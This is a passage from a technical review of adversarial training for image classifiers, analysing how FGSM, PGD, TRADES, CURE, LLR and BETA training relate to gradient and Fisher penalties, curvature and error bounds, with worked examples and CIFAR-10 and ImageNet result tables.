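| −3 (badly wrong) | 0.288 | 0.300 |
| 0.8 (the worked example) | 0.103 | 0.300 |
| 6 (confidently right) | 0.0009 | 0.300 |

The logistic loss never has a slope steeper than 1, so the attack can add at most ε‖w‖₁ (0.3 here) to the loss. It comes close to that limit only on badly misclassified examples. This penalty fades only if the model reaches large margins. If the model is too simple for its data, the penalty remains and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

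Weight decay overestimates the damage a perturbation can do even more when there are many classes. It penalizes the weights as if the attacker could choose a separate δ for each class score, but a single δ can rarely align with the weights of every class at once. In the MNIST comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues, the coefficient that proved too large left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

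### The label loss becomes a gradient penalty

In a deep network the same reasoning works only approximately. Let g be the input gradient of the label's cross-entropy ℓ. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss near x by its tangent:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta,\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g^{\top}\delta=\varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

The product gᵀδ is a sum of terms gᵢδᵢ, so we can maximise it one pixel at a time. Each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the sign of gᵢ, which is the FGSM step. PGD takes more steps, but as long as the loss is linear the signs never change, so it ends at the same corner of the allowed set. To first order, then, FGSM training and PGD training both minimise ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁. With an ℓ2 limit the penalty is ε‖g‖₂. In general, an ℓp limit on the perturbation gives a penalty on the gradient's dual norm, ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q =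 1.

The weight updates of FGSM training and the gradient penalty also differ only by terms of order ε². FGSM training holds the perturbed image fixed when computing the weight gradient, which doesn't change the result because sign(g) has zero derivative almost everywhere.

In the worked example, g is −0.310 times w, so its ℓ1 norm is 0.930 and the penalty is 0.093. The first-order loss is 0.464, and the exact value is 0.474.

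Gradient penalties are older than research on adversarial examples in deep networks. Drucker and LeCun proposed one in 1991 under the name double backpropagation, hoping to improve accuracy on new data. In 2015 Lyu, Huang and Liang discussed how such penalties relate to adversarial training, and Uri Shaham and colleagues described adversarial training as robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up under worst-case data. Ross and Doshi-Velez later revived double backpropagation as a defence without connecting it to FGSM. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues derived the correspondence between adversarial training and gradient penalties for a general norm in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). For Goodfellow's even mixture of clean and perturbed images, the weight on the gradient penalty is ε/2 instead of ε.

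They also ran the comparison that Lyu and his co-authors had left out. On CIFAR-10, they trained small convolutional networks with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial examples and 7-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. The curves for gradient penalties and one-step training nearly coincided, and all the methods, including PGD, had about the same clean accuracy at a given level of vulnerability. The match is good evidence for the theory at small ε, but the test attack could change each value by only 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), less than a sixth of the usual limit on this dataset.

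In the same experiments, gradients shrank on the training images as training went on but grew on the test images, so a low gradient penalty during training doesn't guarantee small gradients on new inputs.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected an early claim about image size. Goodfellow's estimate of a perturbation's effect on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, if the average weight stays the same. But standard initialisation gives weights of typical size 1/√n, so the total effect grows only as √n. The researchers proved this growth for a broad class of untrained networks, then found it in networks trained on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to up to 256 pixels per side. Strong PGD training largely removed the dependence on size but reduced clean accuracy.

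The choice of norm also affects the pattern of the gradient. Training against ℓ∞ attacks should concentrate the gradient on fewer pixels, because the matching ℓ1 penalty tends to drive many entries to zero. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, use this effect to make gradient maps easier to read. For instance, if the attack's limit applies to the ℓ2 length of the change within each patch of the image, the matching penalty is the sum of the gradient's ℓ2 lengths over the patches, which favours gradients that are zero on whole patches.

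### TRADES becomes a penalty on every class output

The KL term in TRADES has no first-order part, because both its value and its gradient are zero at the clean image. The expansion therefore starts with a quadratic term:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F_x\,\delta,\qquad F_x=\sum_k p_k\,u_k u_k^{\top},\quad u_k=\nabla_x\log p_k(x)$$

F_x is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input instead of the network's parameters. δᵀF_xδ is the squared change in each class's log-probability, averaged over the classes and weighted by the network's own probabilities, so it does not depend on the true label.

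This formula clarifies the role of the random start. Close to the clean image, the gradient of the divergence is F_xδ, so an attack that starts at a small random displacement ξ takes its first step along the sign of F_xξ. That gradient is tiny, but its size doesn't matter because the step uses only the sign of each component. Multiplication by F_x also turns the random displacement towards directions in which the prediction changes quickly, as power iteration does in virtual adversarial training.

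Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, turn this into a training objective. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the class probabilities, and let F be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/p_k. Then F_x = JᵀFJ, and for an ℓ∞ attack TRADES becomes

$$\mathrm{CE}(y,p(x))+\frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\big\|F^{1/2}J(x)\big\|_{\infty\to2}^2$$

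The norm is the greatest ℓ2 length that F^{1/2}Jδ can have when no entry of δ exceeds 1 in absolute value. PGD training penalises one row of the Jacobian (the gradient of the true class's probability), divided by that probability, while TRADES penalises all the rows together. The inner maximum in TRADES generally has no simple closed form, because the best sign for one pixel depends on the signs chosen for the others. TRADES therefore needs a search even when ε is very small, but PGD training doesn't.

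Helland and VanHoudnos start with the cross-entropy version of the TRADES penalty and drop its entropy term because they consider it redundant with the clean loss. The term's size makes this hard to justify, since in the worked example it was over 60 times as large as the KL term. Their formula is still correct for the released code, which has no entropy term.

With two classes and a linear score, F_x is p_y(1 − p_y)wwᵀ, and the quadratic term is

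$$\tfrac12\,p_y(1-p_y)\,(\varepsilon\|w\|_1)^2=\tfrac12\times0.214\times0.09=0.0096$$

The exact divergence was 0.0100 at the harmful corner and 0.0092 at the opposite, helpful one. The quadratic approximation gives 0.0096 for both, because replacing δ with −δ leaves it unchanged. Only terms of third order and above make the divergence, which the TRADES attack maximizes, slightly larger at the harmful corner.

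The Fisher penalty limits how fast the output can change. Helland and VanHoudnos prove that if ‖F^{1/2}J‖ stays below L/√K throughout a region, where K is the number of classes, then the vector of class probabilities changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs whose connecting line segment lies in the region. The same limit doesn't follow for the logits, although they say it does, because the logits can change a great deal while the probabilities hardly move when one class has nearly all the probability. This is also how large logits cause gradient masking.

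### Scaling with ε and with ε²

The gradient penalty shrinks in proportion to ε, and the Fisher penalty in proportion to ε². Reducing ε in the worked example gives:

| ε | Rise in label loss | Gradient penalty | KL term | Quadratic formula for KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1030 | 0.0930 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 |
| 0.05 | 0.0490 | 0.0465 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| 0.01 | 0.0094 | 0.0093 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

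On this example, the β at which TRADES matches PGD training therefore rises from about 10 to about 20 at ε = 0.05 and nearly 100 at ε = 0.01. A β tuned for one perturbation limit may have quite a different effect at another, at least while the expansions hold.

The two penalties also weight examples differently. For a fixed w, the gradient penalty is proportional to 1 − p_y and the Fisher penalty to p_y(1 − p_y). If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.05, the first factor is 0.95 and the second is 0.0475. PGD training penalizes such misclassified inputs most, while TRADES most heavily penalizes inputs near the decision boundary, where p_y is close to 0.5.

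An exact identity connects the two expansions. For any network with a softmax output,

$$\mathrm{CE}(y,p(x'))-\mathrm{CE}(y,p(x))=\sum_k(p_k-y_k)(z'_k-z_k)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where p_k and z_k belong to the clean image and z′_k to the perturbed one. If the logits are linear in the input, the sum on the right is gᵀδ. The KL term is then precisely the error of the first-order approximation, which is why 0.474 exceeds 0.464 by 0.0100. PGD training on a linear classifier is the gradient penalty plus the TRADES penalty at β = 1, with both penalties measured at the same x′.

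The remainder can be much larger than the first-order part. In the earlier example, an attack lowered an image's score from 6 to 1. If the score is linear along the way, the gradient formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.012, but the actual rise is 0.311. The quadratic formula for KL gives 0.031, a tenth of the true 0.298. The softmax is almost flat at a score of 6, so derivatives taken there are poor predictors of its behavior five units lower. Both expansions are accurate only when the scores change little, and a small ε doesn't ensure that in a network with large input gradients.

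### Curvature inside the allowed set

Deep networks have a second source of error, because their logits aren't linear in the input. The Hessian of the label loss, its matrix of second derivatives, has one part for each source:

$$H=F_x+\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x^2 z_k$$

The Fisher part comes from the softmax and is present even in a linear classifier, while the other part comes from the curvature of the logits. The small-ε formula for TRADES contains only the Fisher part, although the actual search can find changes in the prediction from any cause.

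Gong and colleagues show that if the input gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the linear formula for an ℓ2 attack of size ε is off by at most λε²/2. In the worked example, λ is 1.25 and the attack has an ℓ2 length of 0.141, so the bound is 0.0125, not far above the actual error of 0.0100. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which makes the bound about 1.5λ. With ten classes, the cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified image is below 2.3, and often far below 1, so the bound is of little use unless λ is small.

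Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear formula directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, and their results suggest that it is often inaccurate. Networks that use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, consist of many linear pieces, and their algorithm lists every piece along a given line. They found many pieces between an image and its FGSM counterpart. The formula could still be accurate if neighbouring pieces had similar slopes, but the gradient at the clean image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average.

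Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that this refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. It does refute the assumption that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same linear piece. But the FGSM images in this test did fool the networks, so the sign of the gradient can give an attack a useful direction even when the gradient's size is a poor predictor of the damage. Networks trained with PGD or with a certification method called DiffAI had fewer linear pieces, in some cases by a factor of five.

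Curvature also explains when FGSM and PGD find different things. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took an ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool. They attacked it before and after with ε = 4/255:

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
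| Before adversarial fine-tuning | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 56.9% |

Fine-tuning also sharply reduced the curvature of the loss. In the original network, the gradient changes direction quickly as the input moves, so an attack that recomputes it at every step is much stronger than a single-step attack. After fine-tuning, the gradient changes direction less, and the gap between the two attacks falls from 38 points to 4.

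They then worked out how much curvature matters on its own. Suppose the loss is quadratic near x, with a gradient of ℓ2 length ‖g‖ and a largest curvature of ν, and suppose it must rise by c before the network errs. The smallest change that fools the network then has an ℓ2 length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

and exactly this length if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the distance to an error is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.73 when ν = 1, and 0.5 when ν = 4. Two networks can have identical gradients at the clean image and still differ by a factor of two in robustness. On CIFAR-10 the gradient lined up well with the direction of greatest curvature after fine-tuning, with an average cosine of 0.90, so the formula should be fairly tight there as far as the quadratic approximation holds.

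A penalty on the gradient at the clean image can't detect such a difference. In the 2021 tests by Helland and VanHoudnos, CIFAR-10 networks trained with gradient or Fisher penalties were more robust than undefended ones but less robust than networks trained with FGSM, PGD or TRADES, and they had the lowest clean accuracy. The gradient penalty's result fits the curvature argument. The Fisher penalty's result is harder to interpret, because Helland and VanHoudnos replaced the penalty's norm with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They describe this as an upper bound, which is true for ℓ2 attacks but not for the ℓ∞ attacks they trained against. In the worked example, the squared Frobenius norm is 1.07, below the squared norm of 1.93 that it should exceed. With thousands of pixels the shortfall can be far greater, so their penalty may have been much weaker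 than the TRADES term it was meant to approximate.

### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether low curvature is a cause of robustness or only a side effect of adversarial training. To find out, they trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds to the clean loss a penalty based on

$$\frac{1}{h^2}\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|_2^2$$

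which compares the input gradient at x with the gradient a short distance h away in the direction z. Averaged over random directions, this estimates the sum of the squared curvatures. Only a few directions have much curvature, however, so CURE saves computation by choosing z among directions where the curvature is likely to be high, such as that of the gradient itself. The distance h matters too. In a ReLU network the logits have zero curvature at almost every single point, and only a comparison across a finite distance reveals how the gradient changes from one linear piece to the next.

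Under PGD-20 with ε = 8/255, CURE raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for PGD training. On a larger WideResNet, CURE reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the two methods as on a par, which is generous given gaps of 7.4 and 4.4 points. But the improvement from zero is strong evidence that reducing curvature causes much of the robustness. The remaining gap could come from larger changes in the loss than the penalty measures, or from directions it doesn't sample.

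### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the failure of the linear formula over the whole allowed set instead of at one nearby point. Their quantity γ is the largest gap between the loss and its tangent:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

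In a PGD training experiment with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, γ was on the order of 10 with one or two attack steps, which is very large for a cross-entropy loss. With four or more steps, it was on the order of 0.1. The first-order formula, which implies that one-step and many-step training are the same, was therefore fairly accurate only for networks trained with many-step attacks. Networks trained with one or two steps had learned a loss surface on which the gradient poorly predicts how the loss changes under perturbation, a failure related to catastrophic overfitting.

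No allowed change can raise the loss by more than |δᵀ∇ℓ| + γ. Local linearity regularisation, or LLR, therefore penalises both parts:

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

Here λ and μ are weights, and δ_LLR is the change at which the loss departs furthest from its tangent. The method still has to search for that change, but it works with far fewer steps than PGD training. In the worked logistic example, δ_LLR is the harmful corner, the gradient part is 0.0930, and γ equals the KL term at 0.0100. With both weights at 1, the LLR objective equals the PGD training loss, 0.474. In a deep network, γ and the KL term match less closely because γ also includes the curvature of the logits.

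Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods on the same architecture, a WideResNet with 40 layers, and tested them on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The stronger attack in their comparison tries to push each image towards every wrong class in turn:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Weak 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
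| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

PGD training ranked first under the weak attack but third under the strongest, where its accuracy was eight points lower. TRADES lost the least, 2.5 points, and LLR lost 3.6. Such drops would be expected if the loss still has some curvature where a weak attack can get stuck. LLR's 2.3-point lead over TRADES needs independent confirmation because LLR's inventors ran the comparison. All four networks in the table used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because LLR assumes a smooth loss. Changing the activation function alone affected accuracy, as PGD training with ordinary ReLU reached only 46.89% under the strongest attack.

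LLR was most useful on ImageNet, where a long search takes a lot of compute. Qin and colleagues report 47% accuracy under a strong attack with ε = 4/255, and training five times as fast as adversarial training on the same hardware. They tested on only 1,000 images, so the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.6 points. The gradient term also mattered more on ImageNet. In their theory, γ alone is enough to control the adversarial loss under certain approximations, but they got better results there by penalising the gradient as well.

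## Theorems on what minimising each objective guarantees

Most of the theorems that connect training losses to error counts assume that the attack finds the true inner maximum, and many cover only two classes. The theorems don't assume that ε is small or that the network is nearly linear.

### Splitting the robust error

With two classes, +1 and −1, a network can classify an input x by the sign of a single score f(x). The answer is wrong when y·f(x) ≤ 0, where y is the true label. A robust error is either a wrong answer at x (a clean error) or a right answer at x that becomes wrong at some x′ within ε of x (a boundary error). In the second case, the score changes sign between x and x′, so x lies within ε of the decision boundary. No error can be of both kinds, so the robust error rate is exactly the sum of the clean and boundary error rates, for any network and any data.

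Gradient descent can't minimise either count directly, because a small change in the weights usually changes no answers, so the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound each term with a surrogate loss φ, a smooth or nearly smooth function of y·f(x).

### Calibration and the ψ-transform

Suppose an input has label +1 with probability η. If the network gives it the score s, the average loss there is

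$$C_\eta(s)=\eta\,\varphi(s)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-s)$$

A loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever the probability η of the positive class at an input differs from ½, scores whose sign predicts the less likely class can't bring the average loss at that input as low as scores whose sign predicts the more likely class. Minimising a calibrated loss therefore leads to the more likely class at every input.

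For the logistic loss in bits, log₂(1 + e^(−s)), with η = 0.8, the best score is 1.39, which gives an average loss of 0.722. A negative or zero score gives an average loss of at least 1. Choosing the wrong class therefore adds at least 0.278 bits to the average loss and raises the error rate at this input from 0.2 to 0.8.

The ψ-transform gives the smallest increase in loss that must accompany an increase of θ in error, so here ψ(0.6) = 0.278. (Formally, ψ is the largest convex function that never exceeds this smallest increase.) Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that applying the inverse function ψ⁻¹ to a network's excess loss, the amount above the lowest achievable, gives an upper limit on its excess error.

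The limit depends heavily on the loss. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), ψ(θ) is simply θ, so an excess loss of 0.01 allows at most one extra error per hundred inputs. For the logistic loss, ψ is nearly flat at zero, so an excess loss of 0.01 bits allows almost twelve extra errors per hundred.

### The upper and lower bounds behind TRADES

The upper bound of Zhang and colleagues, their Theorem 3.1, combines the error split with this result:

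$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\varphi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\varphi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\varphi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)$$

Here 𝓡_φ is the average clean loss, the stars mark the lowest values any function could reach, and λ is any positive number. The first term on the right bounds the excess clean error. The second bounds the boundary error, because f(x′)f(x) is negative or zero when the prediction changes, and φ is then at least 1. The theorem assumes only that φ(0) ≥ 1, but this step also requires φ ≥ 1 at every negative value. The usual losses satisfy this if the logistic loss uses base-2 logarithms.

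The proof also drops the condition that the network classifies the clean image correctly. A misclassified image near the boundary therefore counts in both terms, which makes the bound looser for networks with many clean errors.

PGD training has a similar guarantee, because its worst-case loss in bits is also an upper bound on the robust error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that the bound may be loose. Which bound is tighter depends on λ. In the worked example, where the attack lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5 without causing an error, the PGD loss is 0.684 bits. The clean loss plus the robustness term is 1.275 bits with λ = 1, but only 0.562 bits with λ = 0.1.

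The matching lower bound, Theorem 3.2, applies to losses that approach zero as the score grows. For any level of excess error, there is a data distribution, a network and a λ for which the upper bound is tight to within an arbitrarily small amount. Therefore, no bound of the same form can be better for all distributions and networks.

The construction uses two inputs and a network whose score is negative everywhere, so no attack can change its answer and the boundary error is zero. All of the excess error is clean error, and λ is so small that the robustness term nearly vanishes. The theorem therefore proves that the older bound on clean error is tight, but it does not show how loose the robustness term is on data where attacks succeed.

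### From the theorem to the released code

Several changes separate the theorem from the TRADES algorithm:

1. Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ to simplify the implementation and rely on λ to make up for it.
2. They move λ from inside the loss to outside it, where 1/λ becomes the weight β.
3. They extend two classes to many by using a multi-class calibrated loss such as cross-entropy, and describe this step as a heuristic.
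4. Their robustness term compares two lists of probabilities instead of multiplying two scores.
5. A search of about ten steps replaces the true maximum.
6. The released code uses KL divergence where the published formula has cross-entropy.

Dropping ψ⁻¹ loses the comparison with the best achievable error, but the sum still bounds the robust error because the clean loss in bits is still an upper bound on the clean error. The short search matters more, because the computed penalty can be small even when a perturbation that the search missed changes the answer.

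The switch to KL divergence removes the bound even if the search is perfect. Suppose that an attack moves the probability of one of two classes from 0.51 to 0.49. The answer changes, but the divergence is only

$$0.51\ln\frac{0.51}{0.49}+0.49\ln\frac{0.49}{0.51}\approx 0.0008$$

A bound on the boundary error must be at least 1 for this image, which would require a β of about 1,250. Images closer to the boundary would require a larger β, so no fixed β is enough.

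The cross-entropy between the same two predictions is 1.0009 bits, and it is at least one bit whenever the attack changes the predicted class. Suppose there are two classes, and the class predicted on the clean input has probability p ≥ ½ before the attack and q ≤ ½ after it. The cross-entropy, −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q), never falls as p rises, so it is smallest at p = ½, where it equals −½ log₂(q(1 − q)). This is at least 1 because q(1 − q) is at most ¼. The bound also holds for more than two classes.

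A drawback of this bound is that an uncertain image adds almost as much to the penalty when its predicted probabilities stay the same as when its predicted class changes. At a clean probability of 0.51, for example, the entropy term alone is 0.9997 bits.

KL divergence does give a guarantee for confident predictions. To change the answer of a two-class network, an attack must lower the predicted class's probability to ½, where the divergence is ln 2 minus the entropy of the clean prediction. This threshold is 0.368 for a clean probability of 0.9 and 0.637 for 0.99. If the true maximum divergence is below it, no allowed change to the input alters the answer. The robustness of a TRADES network therefore depends on both small divergence and confident clean predictions, but the KL penalty reduces confidence, as seen earlier from its gradients.

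### How little the tightness test shows

Zhang and colleagues checked their upper bound using a two-class problem, MNIST digits 1 and 3, with ε = 0.1. They trained a small convolutional network with the hinge loss, for which ψ⁻¹ has no effect, and used a 20-step attack to estimate the maximum. An ordinary network made no errors and reached zero loss, so they took the optimal error and optimal loss to be zero.

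| λ | Robust accuracy | Robust error | Gap between bound and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.43% | 0.0057 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 99.41% | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 99.37% | 0.0063 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 99.34% | 0.0066 | 0.0059 |

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* describes these gaps as very small. They are small in absolute terms, but the robust error is just as small, so the bound is about twice the quantity it bounds. When robust accuracy exceeds 99%, even a poor bound can be within a percentage point of the true error. The test would be more informative on data such as CIFAR-10, where around half of the images are misclassified under attack. It also used the two-class formula from the theorem, so its results don't apply to the KL penalty in the released code.

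### What a low worst-case loss guarantees for PGD and FGSM training

Mądry and colleagues rest their guarantee on the value of the min-max problem. A wrong answer always has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so every image that fails under attack adds at least that much to the total. Averaging gives

$$\text{robust error}\ \le\ \frac{\text{average worst-case cross-entropy}}{\ln 2}$$

This holds for any number of classes. An average worst-case loss of 0.10 would limit the robust error to 14.4%, while an average above 0.693 gives no information about it. On CIFAR-10, their wide network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Its average worst-case loss on the test images was therefore at least 0.375, so this inequality could give only a weak guarantee. A low average loss on the training images also doesn't guarantee a low average on new ones.

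FGSM training has no such guarantee, because the loss after one step can be far below the maximum. The same architecture trained on FGSM examples scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD.

### Danskin's theorem and its correction

A low worst-case loss is useful only if training can reach one. PGD training lowers the loss at one fixed perturbation, which might not lower the maximum. To justify the step, Mądry and colleagues appeal to a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss with weights θ and perturbation δ, and ρ(θ) its maximum over δ. Under continuity conditions, the rate at which ρ changes when the weights move in direction h is

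$$\rho'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*}\ h^{\top}\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

where δ* runs over all the perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, the gradient of ρ is the ordinary gradient of the loss at that perturbation, and PGD training takes the correct step.

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary for any number of maximisers. They showed that ρ rises in the direction of the gradient at any one maximiser, and concluded that ρ must fall in the opposite direction. This doesn't follow when several perturbations tie for the maximum, because the worst perturbation can differ between the two directions, so ρ can rise in both.

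*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample. A version of it appears in co-author Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the maximum loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains this maximum. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so a gradient descent step makes θ negative and increases the maximum loss |θ|, whatever the learning rate.

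In that example the weights are already optimal, but the problem can also arise when they can be improved. Suppose there are two weights and two perturbations tied for the highest loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step along (−2, −1) lowers the first loss at rate 5 but raises the second at rate 1, so the maximum rises, even though a step along (0, −1) would have lowered both losses.

Latorre and colleagues' alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), finds such a step. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as computing the best weighted average of the gradients from a finite set of adversarial examples for the same input. In the two-weight example, the averaging coefficients are ⅓ and ⅔, the average is (0, 1), and training moves in the opposite direction.

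Even if exact ties are rare, near-ties matter because a step of ordinary size can lower the loss at one perturbation and raise it at another. Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima that had nearly equal losses and lay far apart. Cevher uses the same kind of evidence to argue that the best perturbation is typically not unique.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged two other gaps: ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere, and PGD finds only local maxima. They argued that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so training makes progress against an attacker confined to that set. That progress may not extend to the full threat model. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a suboptimal perturbation can produce a zero gradient, which stops training even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

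In experiments, the correction has mattered less than the theory suggests. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training early on in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals using statistics from the current batch. PGD training still did better with the usual choice of ReLU and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why. Mądry and colleagues also saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during PGD training, so the method works in practice without the general guarantee they claimed for it.

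Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that if the attacker and the classifier take turns making their best response to each other, training may never settle, even for a linear classifier. For example, suppose a feature equals 0.1 times the label and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it to −0.2 times the label, so a negative weight becomes best. The attacker then shifts the feature to 0.4 times the label, and a positive weight becomes best again. The stable solution is to give the feature no weight. Balcan and colleagues also proved that their model has a unique equilibrium, which is robust. Real training takes small steps instead of complete best responses, which may dampen such cycles.

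### Raising the loss without causing an error

Even an exact solution to the inner maximisation can be the wrong perturbation to train on. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) points out that a defender can limit the error by minimising an upper bound on it, but an attacker who maximises that bound need not cause an error.

In their ten-class example, one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The answer is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation and misses the one that causes an error.

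This mismatch can't happen with two classes, because the loss rises exactly as the probability of the true class falls, and the answer is wrong once that probability is below ½. With K classes, the answer is always right when the true-class probability is above ½ and always wrong when it is below 1/K. The mismatch is therefore possible only when the maximum loss lies between ln 2 and ln K, which is 0.69 to 2.30 for CIFAR-10 and 0.69 to 6.91 for ImageNet.

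Robey and colleagues' conclusion that using a surrogate for both sides "voids all guarantees" on robustness is too strong. The true maximum cross-entropy is an upper bound on the robust error, whichever perturbation attains it, and the inequality above still holds. Their argument does show that a training step at the maximising perturbation may do nothing about an existing error elsewhere in the allowed set.

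Their remedy gives the two sides different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin of the most dangerous wrong class,

$$\max_{j\ne y}\ \big[z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

and the defender minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation this produces. They prove that if the largest margin is positive, the perturbation causes a misclassification, and that otherwise no allowed change does. The attack, called BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. In theory, the resulting training loss is a tighter bound on the robust error than the PGD loss, because it is never larger and still exceeds ln 2 on every image that can fail. In practice, gradient search on the margin can also stop at a local maximum, so the proof doesn't carry over to the trained network.

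On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255, Robey and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each run, chosen on validation data, with the last one:

| Training | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, β = 5 | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA training, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
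| BETA training, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, 10-step BETA training is about as robust as PGD training and has slightly higher clean accuracy. Its advantage is that it keeps almost all of its robustness to the end of training, whereas PGD training suffers robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the mismatched surrogate causes robust overfitting. If so, robust overfitting should disappear on two-class problems, where the mismatch can't occur, but results on ten-class CIFAR-10 can't test that. Oddly, the last PGD checkpoint scored 3.2 points higher under Auto-PGD than under PGD-40, although Auto-PGD is meant to be the stronger attack. BETA training also takes more compute, because on CIFAR-10 it needs nine searches per image where PGD training needs one.

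As a test attack, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading networks from RobustBench. Targeted Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's four components, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. BETA's strength therefore seems to come from comparing logits and targeting each class in turn, which Croce and Hein had already built into targeted Auto-PGD.

Robey and colleagues cite work similar in spirit by Mianjy and Arora, who proved convergence guarantees for a two-class version. Their attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy, −φ(−s), instead of φ(s). Both functions rise as the margin s falls, so they have the same maximiser, and the reflected loss changes only how easy the search is to analyse.

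### Which losses are consistent under attack

A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its average towards the minimum also drives the error towards its minimum. Calibration is enough for this in ordinary two-class classification, but not under adversarial attack, where the loss at one input depends on the network's scores at all nearby inputs.

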